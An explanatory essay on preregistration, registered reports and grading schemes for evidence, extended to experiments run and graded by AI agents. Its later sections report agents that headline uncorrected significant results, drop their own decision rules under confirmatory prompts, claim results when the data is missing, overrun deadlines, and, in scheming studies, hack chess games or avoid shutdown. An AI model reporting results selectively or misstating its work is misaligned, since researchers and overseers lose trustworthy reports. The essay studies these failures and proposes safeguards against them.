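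In a registered report, a journal sends the introduction and methods to reviewers before the researchers collect data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the results whatever they are, including null results, provided the researchers follow the plan. In a second round, reviewers check whether they did, as Pick, Takola and colleagues describe in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*. This is the strictest of the four methods because outsiders read the plan while the team can still improve it.

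### Whether locking changes the results

If locked plans reduce p-hacking, studies that have them should report fewer positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in 71 psychology registered reports with the first in 152 ordinary papers. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and matched 193 psychology studies that had ordinary preregistrations with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics.

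*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examines parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers. One registry in that field reviews each plan before accepting it and doesn't let researchers change or withdraw it once testing begins. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, published before and after registration became compulsory around 2000.

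| Type of registration | Positive results with a registered plan | Positive results without one |
|---|---|---|
| Registered reports in psychology | 44% of 71 papers | 96% of 152 papers |
| Ordinary preregistration in psychology | about 68% | about 68% |
| Reviewed registry in parapsychology | 16% of 100 hypotheses | 47% of 204 hypotheses |
| Trial registry for heart disease | 8% of 25 trials | 57% of 30 trials |

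Ordinary preregistration in psychology is the exception, for several possible reasons. Journals that prefer positive results can still choose them from among preregistered studies. The preregistered studies also had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect and could therefore hide a fall in false positives. Many researchers may have departed from their plans.

The parapsychology result is useful because the true answer is probably "no effect". If psychic powers don't exist, about 5% of sound tests should succeed by chance. The registered studies came much closer to this than the others, but their 16% success rate is still too high. Wiseman and Watt note that registration can't fix flaws such as poor randomisation. Watt helped to set up the registry. Only 38 of its 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

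None of the first three comparisons randomly assigned researchers to register their studies, so the differences may partly reflect which researchers choose to register. PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, an account of a 2024 meeting at the Royal Society in London, reports Anne Scheel's point that guaranteed publication helps researchers most when their results turn out dull, whereas a spectacular result might have earned a place in a more prestigious journal. Registered reports may therefore attract hypotheses that were less likely to succeed anyway, which would account for some of the gap between 44% and 96%.

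According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel. In half the pairs, the two papers shared a lead author or a journal.

The heart-disease trials largely avoid self-selection, because the requirement applied to everyone. But a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked several of these changes. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods (60% and 64%), and most of the later trials had industry support, which should have favoured positive results. Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related outcome other than the declared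 one. If the researchers had been free to choose an outcome afterwards, about half the trials might have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

The study's list of trials somewhat weakens the case that registration caused the decline. Eighteen of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened. Many of them were probably registered after data collection had begun but before publication. Effective new heart drugs may also have become harder to find. Registration is a plausible cause of much of the decline, but its share can't be determined from these data.

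In September 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues that had reported high replicability in studies using preregistration and other rigorous methods. Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that replicability was not the project's original outcome and that Protzko and colleagues had not preregistered their analyses of it, although they claimed to have done so. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the journal's notice, which also mentions "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman, who reviewed the case for the journal, found only a handful of the preregistrations that the paper said existed for its pilot studies. The false claim of preregistration came to light only because outsiders compared the paper with the project's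 public files. None of the comparisons above depends on the retracted paper.

### Vague plans, exploration and severity

Comparisons of published studies with their preregistered plans often find problems. According to PLOS Blogs, Aline Claesen and colleagues checked the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only three either followed their plans completely or reported every deviation. Fourteen included unplanned analyses, and only three of those disclosed it. Some deviations were trivial, but five studies left out planned analyses. In medicine, Wiseman and Watt cite a finding that the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in about a third of registered trials.

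A vague plan offers little protection because it rules out few analyses. Abel Brodeur and colleagues analysed almost 16,000 test results from economics and found no less p-hacking in preregistered trials than in others, but less in trials with a full analysis plan. To guard against this problem in a grading scheme, researchers can register the analysis code, run it on invented data to check that it produces a grade, and have someone outside the team compare the final paper with the plan.

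Locked plans still leave room for exploration, despite the objection that they stifle it. Researchers studying model internals often don't know which layer or method to use until they have tried several. They can explore before locking the plan, as Eftekharizadeh did on a separate set of questions, and afterwards if they label the results as exploratory. Researchers who commit to one statistical model may also stop considering others, a concern raised on PLOS Blogs. The robustness rule in the draft table guards against this because it covers a list of analyses.

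Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, makes a deeper criticism. Supporters often argue that preregistration lets readers judge how severe a test was, meaning how hard it was for the hypothesis to pass. For the philosopher Karl Popper, severity depends on how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than it is on background knowledge alone:

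severity = *p*(evidence, given hypothesis and background) / *p*(evidence, given background).

Registering the plan in advance doesn't change a test's severity under this formula. Suppose a 10-point fall in the rate of lying has a probability of 0.8 if *v* controls deception, and 0.6 on background knowledge alone, because many disturbances lower the rate. The severity is the ratio of the two, about 1.3. Adding a control, which requires that directions found from scrambled labels fail to produce the fall, might change the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.1 and so raise the severity to 7.

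Rubin is right about this, but readers can judge the probabilities only if they know what the team tried. If the team tested 20 steering strengths and reported one, the relevant evidence is that at least one of 20 succeeded, which is much more probable on background knowledge alone than success at a single strength chosen in advance. A locked plan gives readers reason to believe they are seeing the whole test.

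Rubin accepts that preregistration can help under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, in which a test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. But he argues that this benefit disappears if researchers may change the plan in response to the data, because nobody then knows how often the whole procedure would pass a false hypothesis. This is a good argument against informal deviations, but a weaker one against changes that researchers make before seeing any results or that follow instructions already in the plan. A grading scheme therefore needs to treat these two kinds of change differently from others.

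### When a date proves little

In a drug trial, the registration date is convincing evidence that the plan came before the results, because nobody can observe patients' outcomes before they happen. In machine learning, the model and the test questions are often already available, so a team can try 50 versions of an experiment, register the most successful, and then run it again. The plan would be specific and the team would follow it exactly, but they would have written it after seeing the result.

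*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how much a hash can prove in this situation. Moon told 12 versions of four open language models, taken from different stages of training, to answer a question only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

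In another test, Moon stated the probability that an answer was correct and had the model choose whether to give that answer. A model that follows the threshold exactly scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Moon had decided beforehand that a score of at least 0.30 would mean a clear yes, and an interval with an upper bound below 0.10 a clear no. The average score was 0.037 (interval 0.034 to 0.039), which was a clear no. Without these bands, Moon could have reported that models respond to the threshold, because the score differs significantly from zero.

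Moon hashed the plan before the main run but calls the record "self-attested, not a public preregistration". Moon recorded later changes in a log whose entries are linked by hashes, so altering an old entry would break the chain. But someone who holds the entire chain can still rebuild it after altering an entry. Only one entry has an outside timestamp, from after the models had replied but before Moon graded the replies.

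That timestamp gives some protection to results that depend on grading, but none to the score of 0.037, which Moon calculated directly from model probabilities that already existed by then. Moon also kept the hash of the frozen plan but not an exact copy of the file, so nobody can recompute the hash to check it. There is no sign of dishonesty, since Moon discloses all of this and two of the seven main predictions failed. But readers have to take Moon's word for the order of the early steps, which an entry in a free registry could have established.

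### Preregistering for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose testing on a model that doesn't exist yet. Researchers develop the procedure on current models, register it with a list of eligible future models, and run the experiment on the first eligible model released. In the plan, they have to define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to apply it, and specify what happens if the new model gives too many unusable replies.

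To test the idea, Thomas and colleagues gave language models two tasks with known answers. In one, the models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, for 100 pairs in which neither the earlier nor the later day was lower on average. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

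Of 23 hacks on the reviews, 17 failed on the next model (74%, interval 54% to 88%). Of 44 on the diaries, 32 failed (73%, interval 58% to 84%). Thomas and colleagues also registered the experiment themselves, six days before the first eligible model appeared. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. When they added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as the same model did when rerun. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

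However, the diary hacks were weak. A hundred coin tosses produce 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, and only two of the 44 hacks reached 59%, the rate needed for statistical significance with 100 pairs. About a quarter of all the diary combinations reached the 53% threshold, and about a quarter of the hacks reached it again on the next model, so a combination that had worked once had almost no advantage afterwards. The protocol depends on hacks not carrying over, but this result also suggests that most of these hacks were luck, and deliberate manipulation may carry over more often. In the review task, about 12% of combinations reached the threshold, but 26% of hacks did so again, so some of those hacks did carry over.

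Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model without registering a plan does not give the same protection, because a researcher could then search for a hack on the new model. Four of the six models released after their registration had at least one hack. Registering many plans in secret is harder to prevent, though AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo.

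The protocol can be adapted to experiments on model internals if the next model's weights are available. A direction from one model means nothing in another, so the salesman's team can't reuse *v* and would instead register the procedure for finding the direction and choosing the layer. Success would also replicate the result in a second model, but failure would be ambiguous, because the original result might have been luck or the new model might work differently. For a claim about one particular model, it is better to lock the plan and then have someone outside the team write new conversations.

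### What a team may change afterwards

Plans contain mistakes, so a grading scheme has to specify which changes it allows. The rule below bases the penalty for a change on what the team knew when making it. The penalties are conventions, like those in the draft rule table.

| Change | Who records it | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Any change before the results exist | The team, in the public registry | None |
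| A change after the data exist, by someone who hasn't seen the results | An outsider who controls access to the results | None |
| A change that follows an instruction already in the plan | The team, citing the instruction | None |
| An unforeseen correction after someone has seen the results | An outsider, who publishes both versions | The lower of the two grades |
| A new claim, threshold or control after someone has seen the results | An outsider | The original grade stands, and the new analysis is rated no higher than low until the team repeats it on fresh data |
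| A change that the team didn't disclose | Whoever finds it | Very low |

The outsider can be a colleague from another team, but not the person or AI agent running the experiment, since agents also ignore their own plans. Each entry should record the date of the change, the old and new wording, the reason, and which results the team had already seen.

A correction may make the original result meaningless, for example if the scoring program had swapped truths and lies. Taking the lower grade would then penalize the team for an honest correction. Instead, the team should lock the corrected program and rerun the experiment on new conversations.

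Under this rule, adding a hypothesis before collecting any data for it would not lower Moon's rating. Moon hashed the methods for the later analyses of stored replies before running them, but those analyses would still be rated no higher than low because the main results were already known. *JudgeSense* chose its threshold after seeing one judge's results, but could leave that judge out and grade the finding on the others.

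## When AI agents run the experiments or assign the grades

AI agents now run some of the experiments that a grading scheme would have to judge. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that worked on ten faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and data and tested them on public benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the work, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), from another Anthropic project, describes agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using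 only a weaker model's supervision.

An agent that tries many methods on one benchmark may settle on a method that did well there by luck. The best methods in Chen and colleagues' study also worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The withheld benchmarks are the more important safeguard for grading, because the agents could not choose a method by its score on them. Without such a check, readers see only the result the agent selected.

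### Significant results from data with no effects

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how agents choose what to report. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, which were each measured after six and twelve months. The agents could choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the regression. The researchers prompted them to provide one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

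A test of one outcome chosen beforehand would be significant in about 5% of these trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one significant result in about 60% of trials if the outcomes were independent, but the agents ran many more tests than that. When Opus, Sonnet and Sol led their reports with a significant finding, they typically reported running more than 300 tests.

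Those three agents nearly always adjusted their significant findings for the number of tests, and Luna did so for 58% of its findings. But none of the agents ever gave the adjusted *p*-value as the headline result. Depending on the agent, 7% to 25% of the reports with significant findings included it in their opening, and 31% to 85% of the openings contained no concrete reason to doubt the finding. The warning appeared further down, so anyone who copied just the headline into a grading table would have missed it.

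The adjustments were also unreliable. In a separate exercise with real data on minimum wages, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the exercise on random parts of the same data, Sol's count ranged from 6 to 194. A valid adjustment has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported, including ones it would have tried only if the data had looked different.

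### Estimating how strongly an agent selected its result

Researchers can't make a human analyst forget a dataset and start again, but they can reset an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result. Suppose an agent has reported an analysis with a *p*-value of *u* and saved the code for it. The correction then takes four steps:

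1. Draw many random subsamples of the data and run the saved code on each.
2. Separate the subsamples in which the analysis gives a *p*-value of *u* or less (the favourable ones) from the rest.
3. Restart the agent with its original prompt on subsamples from each group, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Call this share *a*₁ for the favourable subsamples and *a*₀ for the others.
4. Calculate the selection multiplier, λ = *a*₁ / (*u a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀), and multiply the reported *p*-value by it.

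If there is no real effect, a sound *p*-value falls at or below *u* in a share *u* of datasets, so the denominator is the agent's overall chance of choosing the analysis. The multiplier is therefore 1 if the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the result, and above 1 if it does so more often when the result looks good.

Suppose an agent searches the results of steering the salesman at many layers and reports that steering at layer 20 reduces lying, with *p* = 0.02. In the replays, it chooses layer 20 in 30% of the favourable subsamples and 10% of the others. Its overall chance of choosing layer 20 is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.104. Multiplying the *p*-value by 0.30/0.104, or about 2.9, gives a corrected *p*-value of 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

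The correction reduced Luna's rate of false positives from 98% to 5.1% on the simulated trials, and from 97.1% to 5.9% on data from three real studies with the treatment scrambled or invented. However, the corrected test misses more real effects. When the imaginary programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test fixed in advance detected the effect in 79% of trials and the corrected test detected it in 49.5%. With an effect of 9.6 points, the detection rates were 99% and 88%.

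The method also takes a lot of computation, since the main simulation used 640 replays for each finding. In 19 of 99 cases the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the multiplier couldn't be estimated and the finding counted as not significant. The correction assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran and selects analyses in much the same way on small subsamples as on the full data. The correction can't account for a person who rewords the prompt after seeing the first answer.

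Researchers who study model internals usually have an easier option because they can generate new data. They can let the agent search freely, freeze the analysis it chooses, and run that analysis once on conversations the agent has never seen. This keeps the full statistical power of a test fixed in advance. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) uses a similar sequence for economic forecasting, evaluating on held-out data after the agent's search has ended. The replay correction is more useful when nobody can collect more data, for example when the evidence is a log of a past incident.

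Selection also varies with the task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. On the minimum-wage data, Sonnet's multiplier was almost exactly 1. Sonnet declined to lead with its most significant finding, explaining that it had looked at about 30 results and that picking the smallest *p*-value would exaggerate the evidence. Yet the same model reported significant effects in 74% of the trials with no real effect. An agent's account of its own conduct is also weak evidence of how much it selected. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, Luna described its further tests as a "breadth check", but its multiplier was 2.42.

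### Prompts that change the conclusion

Giving an agent a belief may be enough to make it favour one result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing views on four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

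The agents' conclusions tended to match the beliefs in their prompts. On immigration, the gap between agents prompted with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The two groups of agents barely differed in the first round, but they diverged as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they picked a final model. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare, but interpreted it in different ways, either of which could appear in a respectable paper. One treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

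Similar gaps remained when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate. A plan that specifies only the outcome therefore leaves an agent too much freedom. The plan also needs to specify the model, the exclusions and the adjustments.

Miao and colleagues propose the *m*-value to detect such choices. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one, and they estimate it by having many agents generate alternative analyses. This resembles the robustness rule in the draft table, except that agents supply the list of analyses. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human teams' analyses were among the most extreme 5% of the plausible range. But the *m*-value depends on the agents and prompts used to generate the alternatives, and it doesn't measure whether an agent chose its analysis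 because of the result. Luna's immigration finding had an unremarkable *m*-value of 0.23 despite its multiplier of 2.42.

Newer models may no longer show the effect of stated beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment with the same prompts and reproduced the gap with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Miao and colleagues had used, but the gap disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Luna was also the model that reported significant findings in 98% of trials without effects when asked for something compelling. A team should therefore include the model version and the exact prompt in its plan, and shouldn't assume that a test of an older version still applies.

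Asher and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of explicit instructions and slanted wording in 640 sessions with coding agents. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of that work and a similar study, explicit prompting could get agents to inflate their estimates, whereas ordinary or one-sided wording shifted the estimates only modestly.

An instruction can also change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) had two agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Each agent completed 20 runs with a neutral prompt. Adding an anti-immigration view to the prompt changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates were essentially unchanged,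 but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal to "rule omission rather than rule softening". A decision rule might count the hypothesis as supported only if four of six estimates are negative and significant. Claude Code left the rule out when it drew its conclusion, rather than arguing for a weaker one such as three of six. A reviewer who compared only the estimates from the two sets of runs would have found almost nothing wrong, and a program that applied the rule to those estimates would have given nearly the same verdicts under both prompts.

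Pressure to confirm a result can also lead agents to answer when they should report that evidence is missing. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) included tasks that nobody could complete because the data or code was unavailable, so the correct response was to say so. With confirmatory prompts, accuracy on these tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Accuracy across all tasks held steady or improved, so the average alone would not have revealed this drop. In a grading scheme, the "undetermined" category would be especially vulnerable, because an agent might grade a control that nobody ran.

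### A rule that the agent wrote and then ignored

The case closest to null controls is *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026). Fujimura gave an agent only a broad area, societal problems that it could study with open data, and let it choose a question, run the study and write the paper. The agent used GPT-6.1-Sol. A second model criticised its candidate questions, and a third, Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the first draft with access to the code and records. Fujimura reported all five runs of the final system.

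In run 018, the agent asked whether satellite embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise satellite images of a place) help to match wetlands with similar patterns of flooding. It compared them with a method that already used public data on terrain, surface water and drainage. The agent planned null controls, including embeddings shuffled between places. Before seeing the results, it also wrote down a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim.

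The shuffled embeddings changed the results as much as the real ones did, so the improvement could not be credited to the information in the embeddings. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement without applying the agent's own rule. The reviewing model flagged this as a critical problem, the only one in the five runs. The agent then rewrote the main result to say that "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established".

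Rerunning the code alone would not have exposed the fault. The reviewer regenerated the paper and its file of claims byte for byte, and refitted models gave the same predictions. The agent had run the right controls and recorded them honestly. It made its mistake when summarising the results in the abstract, much as Claude Code did in the immigration study, although here nobody had asked for a favourable finding.

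Run 017 had a milder form of selection: its abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that gave different results. Two such cases in five runs are too few to estimate how often agents do this. It is also unknown how many faults the reviewer missed, because nobody reviewed the final versions again. But the two cases show that an agent can write a good rule, run the experiment it requires and still draw a conclusion that the rule doesn't allow.

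Fujimura also changed the plan after seeing the results of three runs, counting an earlier pilot and dropping the last planned run. Fujimura disclosed this as a deviation, and readers can judge it because the original plan was registered.

### Which rules to take out of the agent's hands

In Fujimura's system, the agent checked its candidate questions against six criteria and scored them itself. Fujimura writes that "nothing enforces" these checks. A team designing a grading scheme has to decide whether to put each rule in the agent's instructions or in software the agent can't change.

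| Rule | What agents did when left to follow it | How outside software could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Qualify the claim if null controls do as well | Fujimura's agent left the qualification out of its abstract | A program reads the control results and sets the highest grade |
| Draw the verdict from a stated decision rule | Claude Code omitted the rule under a confirmatory prompt | The program applies the rule and writes the verdict |
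| Correct for the number of tests | Four agents put uncorrected *p*-values in their headlines | The program runs the chosen test once, on fresh data |
| Keep to the planned analyses | Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as it had planned | The program labels every extra analysis as exploratory |
| Stop at the deadline | Fujimura's agent extended its deadline by up to 260 seconds in three runs | A separate process keeps the time |

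The last case was an honest mistake. The system had condensed the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent mistook an old message about resuming work for a new one. Enforcement helps against such errors as well as bias, because it doesn't depend on the agent remembering the rule.

For the salesman experiment, the team could keep the test conversations, thresholds and grading program on a separate machine, where the agent can't read or change them. The agent would submit a direction, a layer and a steering strength. The program would run the real and null edits once, compute the effect and the upper bound of *R*, and return the highest grade allowed. It would also write the first sentence of the abstract. The agent could explain that sentence or disagree with it further down, but couldn't remove it.

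Instructions alone don't provide this separation. For example, Fujimura told the agent not to read the folders from earlier runs, but the computer's access controls would have allowed it to. There is no sign that the agent disobeyed, though readers have to rely on the agent's own records to check.

Outside software can enforce a threshold even when it is badly chosen, and it would have passed Eftekharizadeh's smallest model despite the undersized null edits. It also can't check whether the direction is really about deception. Enforcing every rule from the start would prevent an agent from following up unexpected results, which is a large part of its value as a researcher. The team can mostly avoid this problem by enforcing the rules only in the final test. Anything the agent finds during its search would then be rated no higher than low until it passes that test, just like a new claim that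 a human team makes after seeing its results.

### AI systems as graders

A reviewing model caught the fault in run 018, so AI systems might be able to assign grades, not just check them. Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer judge whether each of their agents' analyses contained an error serious enough to make its estimate untrustworthy. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field answered the same question for 40 of the analyses.

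The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on 28 of the 40, or 70%. But the human majority passed 31 of them, so a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed on 78%. The published figures imply a κ of about 0.2, which counts as slight agreement. The human reviewers did not agree well with one another either, averaging 0.30 on AC1, the statistic that Berkman and colleagues used. The question is therefore part of the difficulty, because it leaves each reviewer to decide what counts as serious.

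An AI reviewer was more lenient in the minimum-wage study, judging 98.5% of Luna's analyses to be sound. That may well be correct, since each analysis could be reasonable on its own. But Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and only 7.2% of the others, and even an expert reviewer can't detect such selection from one finished analysis. Fujimura cites research in which reviewers detected selective reporting and similar faults far more often from logs and code than from the paper alone. An AI grader should therefore receive the plan, the code and the full log.

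Researchers have compared SAQAT and other GRADE software with human raters. All of that software applied fixed rules, so the comparisons don't show how well a language model would grade evidence by its own judgment.

*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether language models can grade the evidence behind medical claims. It used 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and a four-level scale from high to very low. When asked for a grade, the models did no better than chance. But a probe on their activations separated the grades with a median score of 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

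The probe may have learned which phrases tend to accompany weak evidence, just as a probe for lying may learn to recognise sales talk. The study's controls suggest this simpler explanation over the idea that the models know how strong the evidence is and fail to report it. The signal came largely from the wording of the claims, and it did not carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. The probe could still help pick out claims for a person to check, since it identified weakly supported ones with a score of 69.2.

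The models' failure to state the grade is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. They saw only a single sentence, without the trial's size, methods or confidence interval, and an expert might struggle with that too. About 96% of the graded claims came from one database of trial reports, where the grade was a band of an automatically computed risk-of-bias score, so most of the "correct" grades were not GRADE ratings made by people. The study is a good reason not to ask a model how strong the evidence for a bare claim is, and not to trust the certainty it expresses in an answer. It provides little evidence about how a model would do with the full studies and a checklist.

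Judging research before anyone has run it may be harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers first discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only judgments in which they reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

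A judge guessing at random on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, not whether the preferred proposals led to better results. Models may do better at grading a finished experiment against written thresholds, which is a narrower task.

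Giving people AI assistance doesn't guarantee better assessments. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared how well teams assessed whether published social science could be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams working without it.

These results favour dividing the work. A program can compare estimates with thresholds, as GRADErater is meant to do for GRADE's official guidance. An AI reviewer with the full records can look for differences between the plan, the results and the abstract. Such a comparison revealed the fault in run 018. People should decide whether "deception" is the right name for a direction and whether the experiment has a flaw that no rule covers. If the AI reviewer can lower a grade but never raise it above the ceiling, its mistakes can't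 make a weak finding look strong, though they can make a sound one look weaker.

A team can test such a reviewer before relying on it. The team could take 100 accurate reports of experiments and introduce a known fault into half of them, for example by deleting the sentence about a failed scrambled-label control. The reviewer's detection rate is the share of altered reports it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of unaltered reports it flags. A reviewer that caught all 50 faults might still miss up to about 6% of similar ones. The team would have to repeat the test whenever the model or its prompt changed.

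## Matching conclusions to the grade, and whether this reduces overclaiming

Many people who read a paper's abstract never reach its grading table. A team can run the right controls and assign the right grade but still mislead these readers with one sentence in the abstract, as Fujimura's agent did when it left out its own qualification. A grading scheme therefore has to cover how the abstract words its conclusions.

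### How often the wording goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals to find out how common the problem is. They placed each claim's method and wording separately on the causal ladder (association, intervention or counterfactual). A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

Of the 185 claims that could have a gap, 53.5% had one (95% interval about 44% to 63%). In 76 claims the gap was one rung, typically because a team had patched activations and then described what it found as "the circuit". In the other 23 it was two rungs, for example when a team reported a probe result as something the model "encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't explain them. The average rate was highest in papers on circuits (64%) and lowest in papers on applied uses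 (35%).

Some gaps may be harmless, since "the circuit" can mean the one the team found. When Joshi and colleagues excused 12 claims whose gap rested only on "the" or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47%. They consider 47% to 54% the robust range, but the uncertainty is wider because AI models did most of the coding. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main ratings under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus, then rated the same claims using the same written rules. Their agreement on the wording was 0.56 on Krippendorff's α, below the 0.6 the team had set beforehand as its standard. Like kappa, α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Depending on the model, 34% to 66% of claims had a gap.

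The coding rules are also open to dispute. The codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. An author who followed the checklist could describe a probe result that way, and the codebook would place the claim two rungs too high. The codebook also ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". This hardly affects the total, because the annotator noted an explicit hedge in only three of the 99 claims with gaps. But it would matter if the codebook were used to test a grading scheme, because GRADE's standard wording relies on hedges.

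Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that findings about model internals are untrustworthy. The rate measures what a reader could wrongly conclude from the wording. In one paper they used for calibration, researchers claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Their method couldn't establish that, but several groups have replicated the findings.

Claims about model performance have a similar problem. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared the leading models on ten public benchmarks. For each pair, Oh checked whether the model with the better average also led by a meaningful margin, won on more than 60% of the tasks, and would stay ahead without the 20% of tasks that favoured it most. In more than half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one of these tests. This shows how often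 calling a model "state of the art" would be an overclaim, but Oh tested only leaderboards and did not measure how often papers misuse the term. Researchers have known about these weaknesses for years without changing their language, so Oh wants conferences and journals to set norms for wording.

### The dispute over scheming

Overclaiming can do more damage when the claim is alarming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticise research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and anecdotes like this persuaded many researchers that apes could form new phrases. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace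 documented every interaction with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues found four faults in scheming research as of mid-2025: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes "hacked" the game, but the researchers counted unexpected moves as hacks, and these might just have been bad moves. In another, models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models "often know when they are being evaluated". But being able to classify transcripts doesn't show that a model recognises when it is being tested itself.

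The critique also suggests a null control. In some experiments, models with conflicting instructions avoided being shut down. Researchers could test the same conflict in a harmless story, for example by telling the model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model departs from its instructions equally often in both cases, the shutdown result may show only how it handles conflicting instructions.

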